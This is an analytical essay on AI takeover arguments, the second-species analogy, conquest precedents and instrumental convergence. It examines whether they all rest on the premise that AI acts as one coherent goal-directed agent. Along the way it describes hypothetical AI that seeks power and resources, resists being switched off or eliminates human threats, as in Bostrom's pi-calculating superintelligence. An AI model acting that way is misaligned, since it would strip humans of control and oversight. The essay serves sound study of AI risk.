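# Unified goal-directed agency as a shared premise of AI takeover analogies and instrumental convergence

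## The two arguments and the premise they may share

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Nobody has observed one, so people who fear it have to argue indirectly, from past events that look similar or from general principles about how goal-seeking systems behave. Takeover is one form of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper that criticises one of the main arguments for fearing takeover, Thorstad (2026) names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the AI pioneers who have voiced significant concern about existential risk.

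Takeover analogies and instrumental convergence are two of the more common arguments about AI takeover. People who use a takeover analogy cite a case in which a more capable party took control from a less capable one, and suggest that AI could do the same to humanity. Instrumental convergence, which does not rely on a historical case, is the thesis that some means, such as survival, resources and power, help with a wide range of final goals (things an agent values for their own sake), so many different agents will pursue them.

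Both arguments tend to bring to mind the same kind of AI, a single agent that wants something and works steadily to get it. But AI might instead be a tool that answers requests without wanting anything. It might also pursue different goals at different times, or consist of many systems with no common purpose. If both arguments depend on AI being a single, steady agent, evidence against that premise counts against both, even though they appear to be separate arguments for the same conclusion.

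### The takeover analogy

The best-known AI takeover analogy comes from biology. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, puts it briefly as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." His longer version is that artificial general intelligences (AI systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities or more) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, one more powerful than humans, and that this is scary.

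The name "second species argument" comes from Richard Ngo's 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo argues that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which is how they came to control the world more than any other animal does. AIs that outdo people at these tasks, and don't want to obey, could leave humanity in second place. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, collects several other versions. Russell calls it the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, never flicked the off switch on humanity. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and that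 a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be much better at this.

Carlsmith writes that the comparison is "very far from airtight logic", and he values it as an intuition pump, a case that prompts a judgement without establishing it. He makes the same concession about a related argument that compares AIs to aliens on their way to Earth, noting that humans get to build the AIs.

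The second version draws on imperial history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo examines three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, with a huge army of local allies, he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and brought down an even larger empire. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, and that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think.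 He adds that he is not a historian and that he finds the cases suggestive, but that they prove nothing about AI.

The conquest version requires a much smaller gap in ability than the species version does. Gorillas had no chance against humans, but Kokotajlo describes the Aztecs and the Spanish as societies that appeared fairly similar.

A recent variant falls somewhere between the two arguments. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fair chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses could have almost any motives, from complete obedience to something quite alien.

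### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the other argument, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that some instrumental values (things worth having as a means to something else) are "convergent in the sense that their attainment would increase the chances" that an agent reaches its goal, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

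Bostrom's everyday example is the tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but most people do, despite having very different aims in life, because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom uses the example to correct Stephen Omohundro, whose two 2008 papers pioneered the idea under the name "basic drives". On Bostrom's account, an AI could seek power because it is useful for achieving other goals, without craving it.

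Bostrom considers five candidate instrumental goals. An agent has a reason to survive if its final goal lies in the future, because it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then. It also has a reason to keep its present final goals, since a later self with other goals would work towards something else. Better reasoning will tend to improve its decisions. Better technology lets it get more of what it wants from the same materials, and more resources give it more to work with. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), observes that resources, information and enhanced cognition all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. He also explains that the thesis is attractive for forecasting because someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental ones, provided the agent is minimally rational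 about means.

Bostrom argues from instrumental convergence to takeover by adding a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence would therefore not necessarily be benevolent. Its only goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi, which has nothing to do with humans. In many situations it would still have reason to acquire physical resources without limit, since more computers would produce more decimals, and to eliminate threats to itself if possible. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats and certainly consist of physical resources.

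Bostrom attaches qualifications that later retellings often drop. An agent among rivals of similar power may not benefit from expanding, and he concedes that nobody yet fully understands the effects of such strategic considerations. An agent without an easy way to gather resources may not try to expand either. Where the thesis holds, it predicts what an agent will seek but not how the agent will pursue it.

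Thorstad finds a gap in Bostrom's statement between the claim that something would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will actually pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether anything would similarly restrain an AI depends on what sort of agent it is, so the strength of the whole argument does too.

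### Two arguments, one assumption

Suppose two people tell a traveller that the last bus leaves at eleven. One read it on the timetable at the stop, and the other heard it from a neighbour. If the neighbour got the time from the same timetable, the traveller shouldn't count the second report as further confirmation. If that timetable is out of date, both reports are unreliable for the same reason.

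Two arguments that AI may take over could both rely on the premise that advanced AI will act as one coherent, goal-directed agent. One combines this premise with a claim about what capable parties did in the past, and the other combines it with a claim about which means are useful for most goals. If the shared premise is false, both arguments fail, though their conclusion could still be true.

Readers can easily overlook P when an author doesn't state it. The author may think it too obvious to mention, or may pick an example in which it already holds. Humans and conquistadors have aims, so a reader who pictures AI in their place will tend to picture it with aims too. The two arguments may also depend on P to different degrees. One might need an AI with a single fixed goal, while the other might need only AI that reliably pushes events in some direction. A discovery about AI could then undermine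 one argument but not the other, even though a loose wording of P seems to cover both.

The agreement between the takeover analogy and instrumental convergence is some evidence for their common conclusion if they reach it by different means, but much weaker evidence if both rely on the same unexamined picture of AI. Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017) discusses Ian Hacking's case of a researcher who sees the same structure through several kinds of microscope. Because the microscopes work by physical processes that have almost nothing in common, the structure is unlikely to be an artefact of the equipment. Two microscopes with the same lens defect would also produce matching images, but the match would establish very little.

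### Counting the arguments

Anyone who tries to list the reasons for worrying about AI runs into this difficulty. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), probably the tidiest such list, has separate entries for "competent non-aligned agents" and "second species". Each entry has its own steps, counterarguments and supporters, though Bostrom is listed as a supporter of both.

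Instrumental convergence has no entry of its own in AI Impacts' list of ten arguments. It appears on the fuller wiki page, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, as one reason safe and useful goals would be hard to find, because most goals give an AI an incentive to gather knowledge and seek power. When a commenter on a forum copy of the list asked which reasons for concern it had left out, one reply was "instrumental convergence arguments".

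In a footnote, Grace and Young warn against treating the ten arguments as ten separate pieces of evidence. They intend each as a different line of reasoning, but the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or draw on independent evidence. Some describe the same causal pathway to the same catastrophe using different concepts. The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, has this warning in the main text, where readers are more likely to see it. A participant in the forum discussion, explaining the wording of a poll, similarly thought it would be a poor question to ask by what factor each argument should raise the odds of catastrophe, because those factors are not independent.

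Grace and Young do not say which of the ten arguments overlap or what the overlapping ones have in common, but their summaries offer a clue for this pair. The entry on competent non-aligned agents begins with the premise that humans will build AI systems that are "agents" and autonomously pursue goals. The second species entry mentions neither agents nor goals. It moves from the superior abilities of humans to the superior abilities of AI, and then directly to the dominance of AI. But when Ngo tried to give the second species argument in as much detail as he could, he added a premise that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. The short version may have needed that premise all along, or Ngo may have been defending one version among several, and another could do without it.

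Some items on the list don't require an AI to have a goal of its own. Under "catastrophic tools", for instance, the worry is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. That could cause a disaster, though it would not be a takeover.

Critics of instrumental convergence have challenged this assumption directly. Amodei argues that the usual case for power-seeking AI hides many assumptions, among the most important being that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says that researchers at his company have found models to be much messier than that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that people who describe these scenarios tend to conceive of an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" whose one overriding goal determines all the others, and argues that such a rigid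 agent could not cope with the variety of a complex environment. Amodei has been accused of attacking a straw man, and one contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, defends him against that charge.

Amodei's own position shows how hard it is to drop the assumption entirely. He rejects the single narrow goal, but he keeps a more moderate worry that some of the strange behaviours AI models pick up in training will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. He also describes his country of geniuses as dangerous "if it chose to" be, which assumes that a great many minds would act as one.

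There are three questions to settle. What does each argument assume about AI, and how strong must that assumption be? Which kinds of AI, such as tools, inconsistent agents or groups of separate systems, would violate it? If an AI does violate it, do both arguments fail, or can one still hold?

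## What "unified agency" can mean

The idea that advanced AI will act as one coherent, goal-directed agent combines four claims. Such an AI would pursue some outcome, its choices in different situations would fit the same goals, and it would keep those goals over time. If it consisted of many copies or many systems, they would act as one party. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so two people who both doubt that AI will be "an agent" may doubt different claims.

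### Five properties

A thing is goal-directed if it acts to bring about some outcome and adjusts its action when circumstances change. This adjustment separates a goal from a mere tendency. A boulder rolling down into a valley stops if it hits a wall, but a thirsty cow on its way to a stream in the same valley walks round the wall.

Coherence is how far one system's choices fit a single stable set of goals, and it can fail in two ways. First, the choices may be inconsistent across situations. A café customer might pick tea over coffee when those are the only options, but coffee over tea when the menu also lists a bad cocoa. Second, the choices may be consistent at any one time while the goals change. Someone who spends her thirties getting rich and her fifties giving the money away may have been consistent within each decade. The first failure can also occur without the second, since a person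 can be inconsistent in the same way for a lifetime.

Unity across systems is the degree to which several systems act as one party with common goals. Similarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. For example, identical twins can be rivals, and a surgeon and an anaesthetist have different skills but work together on the same operation. With AI, it is also hard to decide how many systems a thousand running copies of one model count as.

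Unified agency means all of this together: goal-directedness, coherence in both senses, and unity across systems.

Many agents, each with its own aims, can together cause one large outcome that none of them plans. People easily mistake this fifth property for unity. Drivers who all leave work at five o'clock cause a traffic jam, but none of them is trying to, and none would try to keep it going if it began to clear. A party that wants an outcome will usually act to protect it when it is at risk, so looking for that response is a rough way to distinguish unity from this property.

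### Pushing towards a goal without maximising it

A thermostat is goal-directed in a minimal sense, because it turns on the heating when a room falls below a set temperature and keeps it on for longer if someone opens a window. Goal-directedness this minimal doesn't raise concerns about takeover. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that "goal-directed" is too vague a term for the arguments about AI risk that rely on it. The kind of goal-directedness that makes AI useful might not make it try to control everything.

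Utility maximisation is the clearest version of the dangerous kind. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score. A utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the score depended only on keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the maximiser would take any opportunity, however strange, to raise the expected score. Grace accepts that many utility functions would give such a system an interest in controlling anything that offered some leverage, though not functions that are easy to satisfy or that score only the near future.

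But a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace calls such machines pseudo-agents, which push towards particular goals but are not utility maximisers. She argues that, strictly speaking, every physical goal-directed thing is a pseudo-agent, because exact utility maximisation takes more computation than anything could perform.

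Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. Next comes a device with a slightly better method for adjusting the heat, then one that also controls the windows. After many more improvements, there might be a system that seeks out every good-value opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire. People are somewhere in between, and Grace thinks they may not be very far along, though they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. She also doubts that a single spectrum can represent all the differences, because how consistently a system evaluates its options may be quite separate from how strongly it tends to modify itself to become more consistent.

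People fall short of the far end. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reviews earlier experiments showing that how attractive people find one of two options often depends on whether a third is present, even a worse one. The café customer is therefore not unusual. People also take up and abandon goals over the years, though they keep many of them long enough to finish a degree or pay off a mortgage.

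Grace is most interested in what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like maximisers than people do. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't search for ways to tidy the house, so there is no reason to expect it to find new methods, or to succeed in a house unlike the one its designers had in mind. It also faces no pressure to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happen to lead it to change itself.

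A more capable version might run a business. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, in the sense that they draw up strategies and forecast what competitors will do, as a person with that aim would. They don't invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brains, though this might raise profits, because their makers didn't design them for that kind of behaviour.

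Grace argues that people may have reason to build weak pseudo-agents even if a maximiser would get more done. Customers want a system they can give an objective to, and a pseudo-agent meets this need to some extent. A maximiser might meet it better, but if its owners can't specify exactly what they want, it will also produce more results they dislike. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

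This is plausible for jobs like tidying, where people already know how to do the work. It is less plausible for a problem nobody has solved, such as a disease with no known cure. A fixed set of responses is unlikely to include a method its designers never thought of, so a system that succeeds will probably have to search for new routes to its goal, which the tidying robot can't do. Even then it need not be close to a maximiser, because it could keep searching for new drugs without ever searching for new ways to obtain funding.

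An incoherent system might notice an inconsistency in its preferences and try to correct it, yet remain incoherent. In Grace's example, a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are circular. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers its valuation of oranges to match that of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas and bananas to oranges, is indifferent between oranges and pears, and still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failures are less common than repairs that work, so the example doesn't refute the view that systems will tend to become more coherent.

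### When a group is an agent

The cases so far have each been a single device or person, but a company is made of people with their own goals, and it isn't obvious that the company itself has any. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets out three conditions for being an agent, building on his 2011 book with fellow philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals. And it can act on its environment to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and therefore goes there meets all three conditions.

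The conditions don't mention brains, so an animal, a robot or an organisation could meet them. They are also fairly easy to meet. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency (2016)* reports that the 2011 book treats the three conditions as jointly sufficient, which makes it hard to exclude a thermostat. Its temperature reading could count as a minimal belief and its setting as a minimal goal. Being an agent in this sense therefore implies little about how dangerous something is.

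A company meets the conditions through its organisation. It has accounts and market reports, a plan that the board has approved, and staff who carry out the plan. List argues that "the company intends to raise profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers intend, because social scientists can't make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents. The argument assumes that if a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, there is provisional reason to believe that the thing really has it, which is similar to why physicists accept gravity.

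The same argument excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one would not help explain anything. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They coordinate and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals. Disagreement inside a group does not rule out agency. A firm whose members fight over its direction for years can still be an agent, as long as observers need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

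List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may come closer than any human being to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested agent of economic theory. Grace describes corporations as definitely goal-directed, but says that people understand corporations' goals only vaguely and don't assume that those goals are coherent. The two descriptions are compatible, because List is talking about a firm that does maximise profit, and how closely real companies resemble one is an empirical question. A new owner or chief executive can also change a company's goals overnight, which rarely happens to a person.

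A group can act as one party even when its members want different things. In an army, one soldier may serve out of patriotism, another for the pay, and a third because the state conscripted him, but they advance together because they obey the same orders. An army can also be unified for some purposes and not others. In 1917, many French soldiers on the Western Front refused to attack but went on defending their trenches.

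Ant colonies achieve something similar without a commander. Acorn ants live in small cavities, such as hollow acorns, and have to move when the nest becomes unsuitable. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a colony chooses a new site. Scouts inspect possible sites and lead other ants to the ones they prefer, generally starting sooner for a better site. Once the number of ants at a site passes a threshold, the recruiters switch to carrying the rest of the colony there, including the brood and the queen. The move speeds up as the number of ants in the new nest grows.

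To see how well this works, Chan and colleagues took the roof off the nests of ten colonies and offered each colony two new sites in each of six tests. One colony twice split between the two sites and later reunited. In one other trial, a colony split and did not reunite. So an ant colony usually acts as a unit, but not always.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A group of coherent agents need not be a coherent group, as List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. They start with an example from legal scholarship, in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour would breach a contract of that kind. The judges vote as follows.

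| | Valid contract? | Behaviour in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent. Judges 1 and 2 each reject one of the two premises, so they reject liability, and Judge 3 accepts both premises and liability. But if the court decides each question by majority, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant's behaviour breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This result, known as the discursive dilemma, is a combination of views that no individual judge could hold without contradicting the law.

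A different voting rule would not necessarily help. Majority voting accepts any consistent opinions the members might have, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. List and Pettit prove that no procedure with these three properties can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements when the questions include two separate propositions and their conjunction ("both are true").

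The three judges show why. Two of them think there was a valid contract, two think the behaviour was in breach, and two think the defendant is not liable. A rule that treats all judges and all questions alike has to treat these three findings alike, because each has two votes. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself, and if it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, by holding the defendant liable with no valid contract and no breach. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction but would leave the court with no answer to any of the questions.

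To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its members. The court could vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them, which would make the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. Or it could let the vote on liability stand and give up one of the premises. List and Pettit describe this as a conflict between individual responsiveness, which requires the group's view on each question to follow its members' votes, and collective rationality, which requires the group's views to be consistent with one another.

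Choosing collective rationality can have odd results. In another of their examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each premise has majority support. If they vote on the premises, the company will give up the pay rise against the wishes of everyone in it. Its decisions are coherent, but nobody could have predicted this one by asking each member what they wanted.

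Some of the company's apparent independence disappears if its members vote tactically. The employee who thinks the device won't work could also pretend to think the danger is slight. That false vote removes the majority for one premise and blocks the sacrifice. An observer who treated the company as an agent with a firm opinion about the danger would then misunderstand what happened. Treating a group as an agent explains the most when its members follow its procedures sincerely, or at least have little to gain by manipulating them.

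The same problem can arise over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June another majority vote commits it to more defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If a majority says no and the party has also ruled out borrowing, it can't keep all its commitments, even though none of its members has changed their mind since January. To stay consistent, the party has to check each new decision against its earlier ones and be willing to overrule a majority or withdraw an old promise.

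Ant colonies are the reverse case, in which the group is more coherent than its members. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave ants a difficult choice between two nest sites, sometimes with an unattractive third site as a decoy. Isolated ants changed which of the two good sites they preferred depending on the decoy, while whole colonies kept the same preference with or without it. Earlier research had stressed that groups can cancel out their members' random errors, but these errors were systematic and the colonies still suppressed them. Sasaki and Pratt had expected colonies to do this because they spread the decision over many ants, none of which has to make the whole comparison.

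Collective decision-making doesn't always have this effect. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* says only that ants of this genus are immune to such inconsistency in some situations. It contrasts them with a slime mould whose preferences among foods of different quality change when more options become available. Together, the ants and the judges show that we can't simply infer a group's coherence or incoherence from that of its members. Someone who has measured the coherence of one AI system does not yet know how coherent a large team of them would be.

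### Outcomes that nobody plans

A market is not an agent by List's test, though it too can look like one because it adjusts to changed circumstances, much as a thermostat does. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises, shoppers buy less bread and farmers elsewhere plant more wheat, so the shortage shrinks. Economists can explain this by the choices of farmers and shoppers, each of whom wants a better deal, and they gain nothing by adding that the market wanted people to have bread. The market isn't a single party either, since buyers want the price to fall and sellers want it to rise.

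A species is even less like a unified agent. Individual humans are goal-directed, and so are some of the states and companies they belong to, but *Homo sapiens* has no board, commander or queen, and no other procedure for forming a goal or acting on one. Humans have nevertheless changed the lives of most other large animals. Farmers, loggers and miners have destroyed much of the gorillas' forest without any of them setting out to put gorillas under human control. Since one group can displace another without a plan, whether the second-species argument needs unified agency is a separate question.

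Groups that do act as one party can also produce unplanned outcomes. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been very careless about safety at every level. The company was an organised group with goals, and the sinking served none of them. Similarly, when an army breaks and runs, each soldier is trying to save himself, and together they lose the battle.

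The ant colony complicates the rough test that worked for the traffic jam. No ant plans the move to a new nest, and the decision emerges from many local interactions, as a market price does. Yet the colony keeps going until it finds a home, and its members gain or lose together. A group can therefore be a unified party without a planner. The colony differs from the market because its members' efforts serve a common goal, and the group corrects its course when something obstructs that goal.

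The table below applies the five properties to the seven cases. Most entries are matters of degree, and those for companies and armies describe typical examples.

| Case | Goal-directed? | Coherent across situations? | Same goals over time? | Acts as one party? | Joint outcomes that nobody plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimally | Only within its one task | Yes, until someone changes the setting | Single device | Only in combination with others, as when many heaters strain a power grid |
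| Person | Yes | Partly; a decoy can reverse a preference | Partly | Single agent | Only in combination with others, as in a traffic jam |
| Ant colony | Yes | More than a single ant, at least in some nest choices | Yes, for basic needs such as a nest | Usually, but it can split | Yes; no ant plans the colony's choice |
| Company | Yes | Partly; depends on how it makes decisions | Until owners or managers change them | Usually, despite disagreement | Sometimes, as in the ferry disaster |
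| Army | Yes | Partly; depends on its command | While its commanders' aims stay the same | Yes, as far as soldiers obey | Sometimes, as in a rout |
| Market | Only in that prices adjust to shortages | No goals of its own | No goals of its own | No | Yes |
| Species | No, though its members are | No goals of its own | No goals of its own | No | Yes |

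## What the comparison with species assumes

Humans came to dominate other animals without ever acting as one party, so the second-species argument may not require AI to act as one either. Whether it does depends on its premises, which people tend to state briefly. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, states them in one sentence: intelligence gives people power over other species, people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and they will then have to keep power permanently over things more powerful than they are. AI Impacts adds an account of what human dominance consists of: when humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, humans tend to get their way.

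Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. When humans and other animals want the same land or resources, humans usually get them.
2. Humans get them because of their superior mental abilities.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. AI will want things that conflict with what humans want.
5. AI will therefore usually get its way, and humans will lose control of their future.

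Short versions of the comparison tend to omit the claim that machines and people would want conflicting things. AI Impacts' summary doesn't include it, and Russell adds it only later, when he imagines machines pursuing fixed objectives that people have specified badly. The conclusion doesn't follow without this claim, because a machine could be better than everyone at engineering and strategy and still leave people in charge if it had no use for anything they have.

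Ngo's longer version, *AGI safety from first principles*, divides this claim in two: the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and those goals will conflict with human ones. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks his premises by his confidence in each, given the ones before it. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on human psychology. He also thinks intelligence alone does not explain the human precedent, because people would not have got anywhere without their "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

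The second-species argument therefore needs goal-directedness. Someone convinced that advanced AI will have no goals could accept everything Russell says about gorillas and not be worried. The argument's wording varies a good deal, however, on unity across systems.

### One adversary or many

Bostrom's version mostly describes AI as a single agent. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he observes that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word symbols, depends more on humans than on apes. He infers that humanity's fate may likewise depend "on what the superintelligence does", and he describes a future shaped by "the preferences of this A.I." He also describes humanity as a single agent when he discusses the off switch, calling humans "an intelligent adversary".

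But chimpanzees have never faced humanity as an adversary. No human guards an off switch against them, and hardly anyone has had to plan against them. Chimpanzees can't switch humanity off because billions of people live all over the world, and killing a few would leave the rest. Bostrom's remark is more convincing if the adversary is a crowd, since it might well be possible to unplug a single machine. He mentions that the Internet also lacks an obvious off switch, and in Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* he adds that even systems with "no independent will and no ability to plan" can be hard to switch off. So being hard to stop is poor evidence that something is one agent, or an agent at all.

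Russell moves between singular and plural. His gorilla problem is about "machines", and the sentence in *If We Succeed* is about "entities", but a few lines later he writes that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who can't specify their preferences perfectly. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", which makes it sound as if humans had decided together what happens to apes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in a 2017 blog post quoted by AI Impacts, in which two species both want to be the dominant one and only one can be. The farmers and loggers who cleared the gorillas' forest were not trying to become the dominant species.

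Ngo writes of "AIs" that don't want to obey, and puts "species" in quotation marks. Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay, writes of "AGIs" and of "agents in whose power you might find yourself helpless". He also regrets that the comparison relies on a story of conflict between species, which leaves out the wonder of meeting a new kind of mind. His earlier and more careful treatment, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is explicitly about many systems. One of its six premises is that some of the power-seeking by AI systems will grow "(in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity, so several systems could each take part of that power. Carlsmith also says he is less focused than some other writers on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world.

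Some people argue for a version of the species comparison that has no adversary. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes a "successor species" argument to six speakers. In this argument, AI systems match or exceed human abilities, and humans no longer contribute anything unique and become a bottleneck. The systems can copy themselves and run without help, or are the next stage of development, so they take over the dominant role on Earth. None of the steps mentions a common plan or hostility to humans.

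### The argument in the plural

Suppose that many AI systems come from different developers and have different goals. Each pursues its goals more competently than people could. Many of them seek land, energy, money or computing power, which people also want. When an AI system and a person compete for the same resource, the AI system usually gets it. Humans are eventually left with whatever the systems have no use for, and can't reverse the process. No system has the goal of ruling the world, and the systems may compete with one another throughout.

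Roughly the same thing happened to gorillas, with humans in place of the AI systems. Walsh, Abernethy, Bermejo and colleagues (2003), in *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa*, estimated that the number of apes in Gabon fell by more than half between 1983 and 2000. They identified commercial hunting as the main cause and noted that the spread of mechanised logging had made it easier. The hunters were selling meat and the loggers were selling timber. Junker and colleagues (2012), in *Recent decline in suitable environmental conditions for African great apes*, estimated that eastern gorillas also lost about half of their suitable habitat between the 1990s and the 2000s.

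Disease has killed many gorillas too, but this part of the decline is weaker evidence of human dominance because nobody used disease to claim the forest. In *Ebola outbreak killed 5000 gorillas*, Bermejo and colleagues (2006) attributed about 5,000 gorilla deaths in their study area in the Republic of the Congo to the virus.

Gorillas are still far from extinct. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa* (Strindberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated that there were about 362,000 western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind, and that their number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate it would halve in about 25 years. An essay in The New York Review of Books says humanity is gradually driving the remaining apes to extinction through "reckless behavior". The phrase treats humanity as a single person,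 but at least as one who causes the harm through carelessness and not on purpose.

Large Ice Age mammals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, are a more extreme case, because they died out. Sandom and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, counted 177 mammal species weighing at least ten kilograms that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They compared each region's losses with its human and climate history. The severity of extinction depended strongly on where humans and their close relatives had lived and when they arrived. Its link to climate change was weak at most and appeared only in Eurasia.

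Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) dispute this in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*. They used radiocarbon dates to estimate how human and animal numbers changed over time, and found no persistent relationship between the two, but large mammals did decline as temperatures fell. Their result covers only North America, and small bands of hunters could have done much damage without becoming numerous, so it doesn't settle what caused the extinctions worldwide. If climate was the main cause, though, these extinctions, which are among the best examples for the second-species argument, are not a case of a more capable species displacing others.

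If hunters were the main cause, the example fits the plural version almost perfectly. The hunters lived on different continents, thousands of years apart, and couldn't have had a common policy. The extinctions didn't require one, because a slow-breeding species will eventually die out if hunters kill slightly more animals each year than are born, even if each band takes only what it can eat.

### What the human case required

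People displaced other animals when many individuals competently pursued their own goals, those goals required resources the animals also used, and people could enforce their claims to those resources.

All three mattered. Humans could probably do great harm to jellyfish if they tried, but people mostly just swim somewhere else, because they and jellyfish compete for very little. Rats show why enforcement matters. They eat grain that people want, and people have fought them for thousands of years with traps, cats and poison, but rats still live in nearly every large city. Gorillas, unlike rats, can't hide in cellars or raise a litter every few weeks, and they have little defense against chainsaws or guns.

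None of these conditions requires the stronger individuals to share a goal or to be very coherent. A farmer who can't decide between tea and coffee can still clear a field and keep animals off it. But he has to stay interested in the field for some years, so a system that dropped each goal after an hour would be a poor match for the human case.

A small amount of unity is probably necessary. A logging company is a group agent, and one person with an axe would not have opened up much of Gabon. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations. AI systems might therefore have to form teams to displace people, but the teams could have different goals and be rivals, as logging companies are.

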